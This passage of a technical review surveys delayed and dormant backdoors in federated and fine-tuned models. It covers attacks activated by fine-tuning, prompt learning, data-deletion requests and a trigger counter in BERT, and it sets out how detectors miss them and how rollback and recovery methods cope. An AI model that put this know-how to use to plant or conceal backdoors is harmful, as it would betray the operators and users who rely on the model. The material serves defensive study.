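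An attacker who can only supply bad data has even less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that such an attacker can't plant a backdoor more complex than the model can learn, and so can't hide one cryptographically. This limit doesn't apply to malicious clients in ordinary federated learning, because they can edit their updates directly. It could matter for Google's newest system, in which clients send data instead of updates. A backdoor there could still be hard to find, but probably not for cryptographic reasons.

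## Backdoors that appear only after a later event

The delayed backdoor of Tsutsui and colleagues needed only one more round of ordinary training to become active. Other researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model, customises it for a new task, deletes part of its training data, or uses it often enough, which can happen long after training has ended. Until then the model gives the right answer on most or all trigger inputs, so even a validator with correctly labelled trigger images would find little wrong.

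Only the deletion experiment uses federated learning. In the others, the attacker supplies a complete model and so controls every weight, which no federated client does. Their results still matter to an operator who starts federated training from a downloaded model, or whose clients adapt the finished model to their own data.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It tends to overwrite backdoors, so researchers have treated it as a defence. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) describe a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. The attacker trains a backdoor into an image classifier, then suppresses it without fully removing it. The model passes inspection because it labels trigger images correctly. When a user later fine-tunes the model on clean data, the training disturbs the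 suppression and the backdoor returns. Shin and Park took the idea partly from language models, whose safety training can similarly wear off during fine-tuning.

The experiments tested three networks on CIFAR-10, with either a visible patch or an invisible pattern as the trigger. The fine-tuning data included 5,000 images that the attacker had not used.

| Network | Trigger | Backdoor accuracy before fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy after fine-tuning |
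|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Patch | 0.07% | 94.07% |
| ResNet18 | Invisible pattern | 0.27% | 84.65% |
| VGG16 | Patch | 0.04% | 93.23% |
| VGG16 | Invisible pattern | 0.60% | 48.54% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Patch | 0.49% | 86.13% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Invisible pattern | 0.38% | 58.17% |

(These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives higher ones for EfficientNet-B0.)

Main-task accuracy changed by less than two points during fine-tuning, so a user who tracked only that would have noticed nothing unusual. How strongly the backdoor returned depended on how the user fine-tuned the model. When the user fine-tuned VGG16 on heavily compressed images, backdoor accuracy with the invisible trigger reached 98.95%, about twice as high as with normal images. When the user retrained more of the network's layers, backdoor accuracy sometimes stayed below 10%. The attacker controls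 only the original training, so they can't be sure how strongly the backdoor will return.

Shin and Park ran seven defences against the patch version on ResNet18. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags a model if one class needs an unusually small one. Its anomaly score was 0.67 for the dormant model, 0.78 for a clean model and 4.02 for a model with an ordinary backdoor. Four more methods (STRIP, GradCAM, Scale-Up and IBD-PSC) also showed nothing clearly wrong, and RCS gave a weaker warning than it does for an ordinary backdoor.

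Fine-Pruning did better. It removes neurons that clean images hardly use, so it doesn't need the backdoor to be active. With Fine-Pruning, backdoor accuracy after fine-tuning was about 40% on CIFAR-10 and almost zero on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

*Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), reports much more uniform results for an attack on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The attacker had only ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the user fine-tuned the model on one of five other datasets, with pictures of pets, flowers, food, scenes or assorted objects. Backdoor accuracy was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five. The accuracy of an ordinary patch backdoor fell from more than 91% to between 4% and 64% after fine-tuning, consistent with the usual view of fine-tuning as a defence.

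The result also held when Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method, the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training. Backdoor accuracy never fell below 94%, and it was 96.5% when the user retrained every weight.

They conclude that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task. That is probably too strong, since the attacker's target was always the first class of the user's dataset, and an attacker who knew nothing about the task wouldn't know what that class was. The dormant model also passed all seven defences they tried, which they attribute to the backdoor being inactive before fine-tuning. They report these tests only as pass or fail, and it would be useful to know how the model does on the same tests after fine-tuning.

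Such attacks may not work this well in general. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested four earlier ones under harder conditions, in which the user retrains the whole model and may use rather different images. Backdoor accuracy often fell to between 1 and 3%. Their own attack raised backdoor accuracy by an average of 57 percentage points between release and the end of fine-tuning, with a best result of 97%, but the attacker had to anticipate the kind of task and collect a small set of similar images. Jin and colleagues didn't test the attacks of Shin and Park or of Li and colleagues, so nobody seems to have checked those two independently.

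Their paper also shows how the choice of measure can inflate these figures. One of the datasets has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, and the attacker's label was "no tumour". On a ResNet50, one of the earlier attacks scored 57.0% on the usual measure, which counts every trigger image that receives the attacker's label, even if that label is correct. When Jin and colleagues counted only images whose label the trigger had changed, the same attack scored 1.9%. The score for their own attack fell from 91.9% to 71.8%.

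Of seven defences, only CLIP-Inspector detected and repaired the backdoor, and it works only on CLIP models. The other six left the backdoor in place, damaged the model, or seemed to work until the next round of clean fine-tuning brought the backdoor back. A clean result after a repair, like a clean scan, therefore applies only to the model as it was before the next training run.

In federated learning, every ordinary round is further training on mostly clean data, so a dormant backdoor of this kind would be unlikely to stay dormant for long if a client planted it midway. Tsutsui and colleagues' one-round delay is consistent with this. A longer delay would need a pause in training, such as the gap between the end of federated training and any later fine-tuning by clients on their own data. *DCInject* (2026) describes this local fine-tuning as a standard form of personalised federated learning,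 and notes that researchers expected personalisation to protect against backdoors. The server never receives the personalised copies, so a check on the final global model would come before the backdoor became active, and only the client could run a later check.

It isn't clear that a client could plant such a backdoor. In the attacks described by Shin and Park, Li and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, the attacker sets all the weights directly and releases the model unchanged. A client would need the same delicate arrangement of weights to survive averaging with other clients' updates.

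The supplier of a downloaded starting model doesn't face this difficulty. If that model carried a dormant backdoor, honest clients could activate it in the first rounds, when defences like BaFFLe are normally still off. Rolling back to the first model wouldn't remove the backdoor, because that model already contained it.

### Customising a model with a prompt

Some users adapt a downloaded model to a new task without retraining it. In visual prompt learning, the user keeps the weights fixed and learns a pattern of pixels, usually a border, to add to every image. The user also maps each new label to one of the model's original labels. This takes less compute than fine-tuning, and one model can serve many tasks.

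In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that needs both the trigger and a learned prompt. The attacker supplies the model and recommends the label assignments, and the user learns the prompt on clean data without interference. They tested the backdoor on three networks and three tasks: CIFAR-10, house numbers and satellite images.

Before customisation, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of trigger images from ImageNet. A perfect classifier would give that label just as often, because ImageNet's test set has 1,000 equally common classes. With a learned prompt, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to about 97 to 99% of trigger images, compared with 11 to 23% for a clean ResNet50 with its own prompt.

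The attacker doesn't need the user's own data. When the attacker prepared the model with images from a similar collection, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 97.64%. With photographs of faces, backdoor accuracy was 79.26%, but main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.5%, which any user would have noticed.

The poisoned models weren't quite as ordinary as Yang and colleagues suggest. Poisoning lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to about 72%. With a prompt, the poisoned model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for a clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A user who knew how well prompt learning normally works on this network might have found that suspicious, though most users would presumably welcome the higher accuracy. The paper also reports that the clean and poisoned versions of ResNet50 both mislabelled 24.16%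 of trigger images before customisation, which is hard to reconcile with the poisoned version's error rate of about 28% on ordinary images.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for a trigger, classified all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, nearly always detected the BiT models, which had the most pre-training, but missed most of the others. NAD left backdoor accuracy at 99.1% on a ResNet50. CLP removed the backdoor from a ResNet18 but cut main-task accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%, and D-BR ruined the model without removing the backdoor.

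The Help Net Security news report *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes these failures to timing, since the user scans the model while the backdoor is inert and the clean result covers only that period. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation. But it doesn't fit their description of the tests, in which they ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the model with a learned prompt attached, when the backdoor should have been active. If the description is right, two of the three detectors still missed it completely, and repeating the scan after customisation wouldn't have been enough.

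Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems. In a federated system, a client could learn a prompt for the finished global model on its own device, where the server couldn't test the two together. As with fine-tuning, nobody in these studies tried to plant the backdoor through client updates.

### A request to delete data

People and organisations can have a legal right to withdraw their data, and a model trained on that data may then have to change too. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The simplest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. Faster methods adjust the existing model to approximate the result of retraining.

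In *Badfu*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a data-deletion request to make a hidden backdoor appear in federated learning. They simulated five organisations that all take part in every round, one of which is malicious. The malicious organisation's training data contains some examples that teach the backdoor and others that counteract it, and the two largely cancel out in the updates it sends. After training ends, it asks the server to delete only the counteracting examples. The backdoor appears once the server complies.

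This client needs much less access than the attackers in the previous experiments. It controls only its own data, trains as instructed, doesn't enlarge its updates, and asks to delete only data it actually used. It does hold most of the examples of the class it wants the model to output, which is plausible for a specialist hospital, for example. Less than 2% of all the training data was poisoned.

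The table gives backdoor accuracy for a patch trigger. FedEraser, one of the faster methods, reuses updates that the clients saved during training.

| Data and network | Before the request | After training from scratch | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

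Main-task accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. Two other fast methods also exposed the backdoor, with FedU raising backdoor accuracy from 24.1% to 60.1% on MNIST and SIFU raising it from 14.7% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10. In the main tests, the more thorough deletion, which took more care over the client's legal rights, produced the stronger backdoor.

When an honest client asked for deletion instead, backdoor accuracy fell from 24.1% to 14.0% on MNIST and from 21.6% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10. An operator who tested the deletion procedure with an honest client's data would therefore have found no problem.

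The backdoor was only partly dormant before the request, though. The model already gave the attacker's label to about a quarter of trigger images on MNIST and, in one configuration, to nearly 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A clean MNIST model with over 97% accuracy would rarely give that label to a picture of another digit unless the patch itself confused it. A validator could well have noticed something during training, but probably only with trigger images.

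Defences during training made the backdoor harder to see. When the server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter, backdoor accuracy rose from 1.1% before the deletion request to 84.0% after the deletion on MNIST, and from 6.6% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10. A trimmed mean, which ignores extreme values, gave a similar pattern. An operator who compared backdoor accuracy with and without these rules at the end of training would have concluded that the rules worked.

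Lu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the trained model before the deletion. It missed the dormant backdoor, but it also missed an ordinary, active one and flagged a harmless class in a clean model. These results are stronger evidence that Neural Cleanse is unreliable in federated learning than that dormancy hides a backdoor from it.

"Dormant" describes a backdoor that appears after FedEraser better than one that appears after retraining from scratch. FedEraser starts from the old updates, so a hidden influence in them can emerge. Retraining from scratch discards the old model, and the new model learns the backdoor during the new run because the client still holds the examples that teach it but no longer has those that counteract them. From the server's side, that run is an ordinary poisoning attack, and a check after every round would have the same chance of catching it as any other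 slow poisoning. The danger is that the operator treats retraining as routine and leaves the checks off. The paper doesn't make clear whether the median rule was also applied during the deletion, so it doesn't settle how well such checks would work.

A rollback would also run into a legal problem here. Restoring the model from before the deletion would suppress the backdoor again, but it would bring back the influence of data that the client has a right to withdraw. (Removing everything the client contributed is a different matter, and belongs with recovery.)

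Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data in a deletion request with normal training data and refuse suspicious requests. In federated learning the server normally has neither set of data, so it would need the client's cooperation or some privacy-preserving test. They also suggest testing the model before and after each deletion, which seems easier.

In the experiment, the attacker controls a fifth of the participants and takes part in every round. Lu and colleagues didn't test a system with many phones, but they acknowledge that it would be harder to attack, because each phone takes part less often and honest updates outweigh the attacker's.

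Similar attacks exist outside federated learning. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker's examples are all correctly labeled, so a check for wrong labels would find none. Shin and Park object that attacks of this type are less practical than theirs, because few services offer unlearning and the attacker has to return to request it. Having to make the request is a real drawback because it leaves a record of who made it, but it also lets the attacker choose when the backdoor appears, which fine-tuning doesn't.

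### A set number of encounters with the trigger

Ding and colleagues added a counter to a language model to record how many inputs have contained the trigger. The model answers those inputs normally until the count reaches a preset number, and from then on gives the attacker's answer. Unlike the backdoors described so far, this one needs no later change to the model or to what surrounds its inputs.

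The test used BERT, a small language model by current standards, and four datasets of short texts, one labelled for sentiment and three for toxic language. The preset number of encounters was 500. The backdoor almost never worked in the first 400 encounters and worked only occasionally in the next 100. After that, backdoor accuracy was between 98.7 and 100%. Main-task accuracy was less than one point below that of a clean model.

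A tester who tries the trigger a few times sees the model behave normally, because the count is still low. A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by trying it more than 500 times in a row, but the attacker could set a higher number. In the paper's example of a chatbot that eventually recommends a fraudulent share, the number is 10,000.

The "immediacy assumption" that Ding and colleagues criticise concerns the time between a trigger and the resulting behaviour, whereas the immediate-anomaly assumption concerns the time between an update and the resulting anomaly. A backdoor can satisfy either assumption without the other. For example, the backdoor of Tsutsui and colleagues violates the immediate-anomaly assumption, but once active it responds immediately to a trigger image.

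Ding and colleagues deny that either Shin and Park's backdoor or Tsutsui and colleagues' backdoor has a "genuine temporal delay", because both are activated by training rather than by something that happens while the model is running. By that standard, a backdoor activated by a deletion request wouldn't have a genuine delay either.

Ding and colleagues also claim that most defences rest on the immediacy assumption. The claim is fair for one large group. STRIP checks how a model responds to altered inputs, and Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that changes the model's answers, so both need the backdoor to respond during the test. Other examples on their list don't fit the claim well. ONION deletes words that look out of place in a sentence, regardless of how the model responds to them, and Fine-Pruning chooses which neurons to prune by their activity on clean inputs. They also cite ReVeil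 as an advanced defence from 2025, but its title describes it as a concealed backdoor attack that uses machine unlearning.

The claim fits federated defences even less well. A cap on update size involves no trigger, and BaFFLe checks for side effects on ordinary data. Both methods depend instead on an update or its side effects being visible in time.

Their experiments don't establish the claim either. On the dataset used for the main defence tests, backdoor accuracy was 99.2% without a defence and between 96.9 and 97.9% with ONION, STRIP, RAP or CUBE. But these figures were measured after the backdoor had activated. Two backdoors that act immediately survived the same defences almost as well, with at least 90% backdoor accuracy in every case, so the defences were weak in this test with or without a delay. Ding and colleagues also argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday words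 as triggers, because the words could appear often in the model's input without causing misbehaviour. That is plausible, but they tested only rare letter strings such as "cf".

A federated client couldn't install this backdoor, because the counter is an addition to the model's structure and a client sends only changes to existing weights. An attacker needs access to the model file to insert the counter, so those who supply the model or its software could install it. The counter also returns to zero by default when someone reloads the model, so sending out a fresh copy each round would keep restarting it. Ding and colleagues concede that a careful manual inspection of the structure might reveal the addition, and an operator with a trusted copy could look for differences.

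### The events compared

Checking the global model after each training round does not by itself cover any of these events. The table lists what a defender would have to retest and when.

| Event | Length of delay | Who causes the event | Could a federated client bring it about? | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data (Shin and Park; Li and colleagues; Jin and colleagues) | Until the next training on clean data; the attacker doesn't choose the date | The user, or honest clients who train or personalise the model | Yes, by ordinary training, but nobody in these studies planted the backdoor through client updates | Backdoor tests on the fine-tuned model, on the client's device if the model is personalised |
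| Prompt learning (Yang and colleagues) | Until a user learns a prompt for a suitable task | The user | Yes, on its own copy, but planting the backdoor from a client is untested | Tests of the model and prompt together, with better detectors than Neural Cleanse or ABS |
| Deletion of data (Lu and colleagues) | As long as the attacker waits after training | The malicious client makes the request and the server carries it out | Yes, shown with one malicious client in five | The per-round checks during any retraining, and all final tests on the model after deletion |
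| A count of trigger inputs (Ding and colleagues) | 500 encounters in the tests; the attacker sets the number | Anyone whose inputs contain the trigger | It could supply the inputs, but couldn't install the counter through weight updates | Inspection of the model's structure whenever a new file arrives, and monitoring of its answers in use |

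## Detection and recovery with a longer memory

An operator who suspects that anomalies may appear late can keep more history. The server could use that history to roll back further, trace a backdoor to its source, rebuild the model without the malicious clients, or assess each client on its record.

### How far to roll back

If the anomaly appears d rounds after the poisoned update, the server has to go back d + 1 rounds. For example, if the update enters in round 50 and the anomaly appears in round 53, d is 3, and the server must undo four rounds, 50 to 53, to return to the last model without the poison. BaFFLe assumes there is no delay, in which case going back one round is enough.

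Going back further makes every false alarm more expensive. Let f be the false-alarm rate per round and k the number of rounds the server goes back. A clean round without an alarm moves training forward by one round, while a false alarm cancels that round and k − 1 earlier ones. Average progress per round is therefore

(1 − f) − f × (k − 1) = 1 − kf

BaFFLe's lowest false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 with a window of 20 was 2.9%. At that rate, the cost rises quickly:

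| Rounds undone per alarm | Longest delay covered | Work lost to false alarms | Rounds needed for 1,000 rounds of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.9% | 1,030 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.8% | 1,062 |
| 10 | 9 | 29% | 1,408 |
| 20 | 19 | 58% | 2,381 |
| 30 | 29 | 87% | 7,692 |

At 35 rounds, the model would on average lose ground. At BaFFLe's higher rate of 4.3%, that would already happen at 24. (The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent of one another.)

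The operator doesn't know d. Going back two rounds would cover the one-round delay that Tsutsui and colleagues produced, and losing 6% of the work seems acceptable for that. But it wouldn't cover a longer delay, and an attacker who learned the depth would know what delay to aim for. Covering a ten-round delay would mean losing 32% of the work. Any fixed depth could be too shallow, because nobody has shown an upper limit on the delay.

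A variable rollback depth would probably waste less training. The server could go back one round after a first alarm and further if another follows. In the repeated-rollback loop, the second alarm would take it back two rounds, to the clean model. The chance that two given consecutive rounds both raise false alarms is less than 1 in 1,000, so the deeper rollbacks would add little wasted training. However, a backdoor that stayed quiet for several rounds after each restart could defeat this rule unless the server also counted older alarms. Tsutsui and colleagues didn't test a variable depth.

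Even a rollback that goes back far enough leaves the malicious client in the system. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random per round and has to repeat 11 rounds, there is a 69% chance that it will select the malicious client at least once, and that client can then poison the model again. To prevent this, the operator has to find out which client sent the poisoned update, but if the anomaly appears late, the clients in the alarm round may all be honest.

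### Tracing a backdoor after someone uses it

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Never Too Late*, assumed that checks during training had failed. They studied intermittent poisoning, in which a few malicious clients poison some rounds and behave honestly in between. On MNIST, with 100 clients and ten participating in each round, three attackers who poisoned five rounds raised backdoor accuracy to about 94%, while main-task accuracy stayed stable.

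They also tested FedCav, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, which marks a round as abnormal if at least half of the clients report unusually high error on their own data. It raised no alarm in any of the five rounds, even though the backdoor was already active. The model's error on ordinary data didn't change enough to trigger an alarm.

Their remedy begins once somebody finds a single input that activates the backdoor in the finished model. The defender doesn't need to know which part of the input is the trigger, but the server must have saved every global model and every client's updates. The remedy then works in three steps.

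To find the attack rounds, the server runs the captured input through each saved global model and measures how closely the output resembles that of the finished, backdoored model. Every model after the first successful attack inherits the backdoor, so the server looks for jumps in similarity rather than just high values. In an invented example with similarities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.55, 0.56, 0.54, 0.90 and 0.91 over eight rounds, the suspicious jumps are in rounds four and seven. The method uses three measures of similarity and a majority vote of three outlier detectors.

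To identify the attackers, the server counts how often each client took part in the suspicious rounds. Suppose three of 100 clients are attackers, and they took part in all five attack rounds along with seven honest clients each time. By chance, about four of the 97 honest clients would appear in at least two of those rounds, but usually none would appear in three. Zeng and colleagues mark clients that appear more than twice.

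**Repairing the model.** The server subtracts the suspects' stored updates from the finished model and rescales the result.

The abstract gives an accuracy of about 80% for finding attack rounds. That figure is precision, the share of flagged rounds that really were attacks. The share of attack rounds that the method found was much lower:

| Dataset | Attack rounds | Flagged rounds that were attacks | Attack rounds found |
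|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 81.7% | 58.3% |
| MNIST | 12 | 86.5% | 48.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 86.1% | 63.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 88.3% | 35.3% |

Zeng and colleagues explain that once the backdoor is established, further poisoning changes the model too little to stand out. Only the first attack round matters for a rollback, and they don't report how often the method found it.

Identifying the attackers was harder. The abstract gives an accuracy of about 50%. Across all the tests, the method found between 41 and 83% of the attackers. Between 46 and 79% of the clients it flagged were malicious, so an operator who banned every flagged client would also ban many honest ones.

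The repair still removed most of the backdoor. In the split-trigger tests, each attacker trained on only part of the trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoor accuracy, before and after | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole | 97.6% → 5.6% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
| MNIST, split | 98.4% → 18.0% | 98.9% → 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole | 99.5% → 8.0% | 87.5% → 82.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, split | 99.8% → 18.9% | 85.3% → 79.9% |

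The 5 to 6% performance loss reported in the abstract matches the Fashion-MNIST results. The repaired models were 3 to 10 points less accurate than a model that had not been attacked.

Subtraction has a weakness in principle because it leaves in place what honest clients learned from the poisoned models. The paper proves a limit on how far the repaired model can be from a "healthy" one, but it builds the healthy model from the same honest updates, as if clients would have sent them without the attack. The repair worked on two simple image datasets, which suggests the problem was small there. It might be larger for a backdoor that later training brings out.

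### Rebuilding the model from stored updates

The safest remedy is to remove the malicious clients and train again from the beginning, but then every remaining client has to repeat all its work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) aims to produce nearly the same model with far less work from the clients. The server repeats the training from the initial model but estimates most of the clients' updates itself.

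Each client's update depends on the model it started from, and without the malicious clients that model would have been different. The server therefore corrects the stored update:

estimated update = stored update + H × (rebuilt model − stored model)

Here H describes how fast the client's update changes as the model changes. In this paper, an update is a gradient, which the server subtracts from the model. Suppose a model has one parameter, its stored value was 1.0, the client sent 0.30, and H is 0.5. If the rebuilt model's value is 0.8 in the same round, the estimated update is 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.20. A real model has far too many parameters for the server to compute H directly, so the server approximates its effect from a few recent rounds in which the client sent an actual update.

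Estimation errors can build up, so the clients still compute some real updates. By default, they do this in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. The server also requests a real update when an estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule has each client compute updates in 222 rounds, 88.9% fewer than if it computed one every round.

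Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a set of shopping records, and sensor data from 30 people's smartphones. The tests on the first three datasets used 100 clients. In one test on MNIST, 40 malicious clients raised backdoor accuracy to 100%. FedRecover and complete retraining both reduced it to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary images. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work that retraining required.

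They also tried reusing the stored honest updates without correction, and the resulting models did little better than random guessing. This is good evidence that a server can't delete the malicious updates from a long history and keep the rest unchanged. Subtraction probably worked for Zeng and colleagues because they removed a few updates from a short attack, whereas here the malicious clients had attacked in every round.

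Cao and colleagues prove that, after many rounds, the distance between the rebuilt and retrained models is at most

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

where η is the learning rate, M the largest estimation error in any round, and μ the strong convexity of the loss. For a small learning rate, this is roughly 2M/μ. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss isn't convex, so the case for using FedRecover on them rests on the experiments.

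FedRecover doesn't require d, because it always returns to the initial model. Cao and colleagues say simple rollback may fail partly because the attack round is unknown. FedRecover does need a list of malicious clients, though the list can contain mistakes. When the detector missed up to half of the attackers, FedRecover usually did about as well as retraining with the same attackers present, except under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more. Real detectors may miss a larger share. FLDetector, which Cao and colleagues cite as an example, missed most malicious updates in the BackFed benchmark, though a detector that misses many updates may still eventually catch the client sending them.

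Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that storing everything and starting from the first model is wasteful. Their method, Crab, keeps the 60% of rounds in which the global model changed most. Within those rounds, it keeps the 70% of clients whose updates were closest in direction to the combined update, so the server stores 42% of all updates.

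Once the operator has identified the malicious clients, Crab chooses how far to roll back. It adds up those clients' influence on each stored model and picks the latest model in which that total is below a set fraction (30% in the main tests) of the honest clients' influence. In an invented example:

| Stored model | Honest influence so far | 30% of that | Malicious influence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
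| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 7.2 | 8 |

The server would restore model 2, and the remaining clients would train from there. The server would keep the direction of each client's new update but scale the update to the length of the stored one.

The tests used 20 clients and 40 rounds. When half of the clients carried out a backdoor attack on MNIST, main-task accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for complete retraining. Backdoor accuracy fell to about 10%, which means the backdoor was practically gone, because a tenth of the test images really belonged to the attacker's class. A round of recovery took 0.68 seconds on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for a round of retraining, but on CIFAR-10 the times were much closer, at 11.64 and 12.14 seconds.

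The adaptive rollback itself saved few rounds of training in these tests, because recovery started from rounds 5 to 7 with few attackers and from round 2 or 3 when half of the clients were malicious. The rollback would presumably save many more rounds if the attack began late in a long run.

Crab accepts a starting model that still contains some malicious influence. That is reasonable for attacks on accuracy, where a little influence does little harm, but riskier for backdoors, because the threshold measures the size of the malicious updates and not whether the backdoor works. "Certified" in the title refers to a bound on the distance between the recovered and retrained models. The bound grows with the number of recovery rounds, and a model close to a clean one could still contain a backdoor.

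FedRecover and Crab also weaken an argument for detecting attacks during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding a backdoor only afterwards makes all the earlier training worthless, but with a stored history, much of that training is still usable. Cao and colleagues add that FedRecover could remove an honest client who wants to leave. The method might also help against the deletion attack of Lu and colleagues, since removing the whole client would remove both the examples that teach the backdoor and those that hide it.

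### Carrying evidence from round to round

Both recovery methods need a separate way to identify the attackers. Like worker momentum and the cumulative-sum test, a detector can use evidence from several rounds to do this. FLDetector, an early example, predicts each client's next update from that client's past updates and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction.

A more recent example is FedMAST, the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (September 2026). It keeps statistics on the updates it accepted in the last 20 rounds and a separate record for each client, so it should need much less space than FedRecover.

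In FedMAST, the server describes each update by 22 features, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change falls in the last layers. It then computes three main scores, which measure how much the update differs from the others in the round, how unusual its combination of features is, and how much it differs from the accepted history. The server normally excludes an update if at least two of these scores are too high.

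A further score follows slow changes in a client's behaviour. Each time the client takes part, the server measures whether certain patterns in the weights have shifted in the direction typical of an attack. It then updates a running average:

new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × latest measurement

As with worker momentum, the averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent noise, here to about 42% of its original value, but does not reduce a constant shift.

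BaFFLe, as Andreina and colleagues designed it, treats every model it has accepted as trustworthy. FedMAST has stricter rules for what enters its history. It leaves the history unchanged after any round it flags as suspicious, for example when the accepted updates lie further from the historical norm than the rejected ones. In such a round, it also combines the updates by a more cautious rule, which in the experiments was the median of each parameter. Even after a normal round, only updates with a suspicion score at or below the median enter the history.

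The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds. Across six attacks, backdoor accuracy averaged 1.5% and main-task accuracy 94.8%. FedMAST also rejected every malicious update from an attacker who knew its design and tried to evade it. When half of the clients in each round were malicious, backdoor accuracy still averaged only 8.2%, though it was 14.3% in the final round.

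The best evidence that memory helps comes from an attack called LGA, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones in every layer.

| Version of FedMAST | Malicious updates caught | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Without the stored history | 67.5% | 5.7% |
| Weight patterns judged one round at a time, ignoring direction | 34.6% | 22.7% |

The last version drops both the memory and the direction of the shift, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Memory mattered less against other attacks. Against one that splits the trigger among several clients, FedMAST caught every malicious update even without the historical score, but it rejected 9.1% of honest updates, compared with none when the score was included.

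While providing this protection, FedMAST also rejected 13.5% of honest updates. Five clients with unusual data accounted for a third of those rejections, and FedMAST rejected 69% of their updates.

FedMAST also needs to recognise a client when it returns, although a pseudonym is enough. The paper leaves attackers who return under new identities to future work. FedMAST can't exclude a client based on its slow-change score until that client has taken part five times, which takes about 50 rounds on average if the server picks ten of 100 clients each round. In Google's Gboard run, most devices would never have taken part five times. This kind of memory suits a group of hospitals or banks better than millions of phones.

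Other detectors also use information from earlier rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* cites *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) and *MARS*, a recent defence. Zhang and colleagues' method compares clients only within a round. It removes the most obvious outliers and repeats the comparison, because the remaining attackers then stand out more. This helps against several attackers in the same round but not against one whose updates look suspicious only over time.

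### How these methods might handle a deliberate delay

None of these papers tested a backdoor designed to show late. *Never Too Late* and *FedRecover* appeared before Tsutsui and colleagues presented their delayed backdoor, and the later papers used other attacks. We can therefore only infer how well the methods would work against one.

The tracing method of Zeng and colleagues might identify the wrong clients as attackers. It looks for the round in which the model's response to the trigger changed. If the backdoor shows up one round late, the largest change would come in the round after the poisoned update, when every client might be honest. The method compares the model's full output, not just the chosen label, so it might detect a smaller change in the round of the poisoned update. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if attackers appear no more often than honest clients,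 and Tsutsui and colleagues' attacker needed only one round.

FedRecover should work regardless of the delay, provided a detector identifies the right client and the initial model is clean. Crab is less certain to work because it stores only the rounds in which the global model's predictions changed most, and a subtle poisoned update might change them very little. If Crab didn't store that round, it would treat the malicious influence there as zero and might restore a model that already contained the backdoor.

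FedMAST decides whether to accept an update before averaging, so it would have to recognise the poisoned update on arrival, and a client that attacks only once leaves no pattern across rounds to detect. It might well succeed anyway, because the delayed attack used an enlarged update, and FedMAST rejected 96.5% of the malicious updates in a test with another attack that enlarges them. However, the attacks in that test continued over many rounds.

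### What a longer memory costs

The storage needed depends mainly on whether the server keeps individual updates. FedRecover needed up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image model. With 6,500 devices per round, as in the Gboard run, storing every update takes 6,500 times as much space as storing only the global model from each round.

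Stored updates are also a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues note that the history adds no risk if an intruder controls the server during training, because the intruder would see the updates anyway. If the intruder gets in after training, the history may expose clients whose updates the server would otherwise have deleted.

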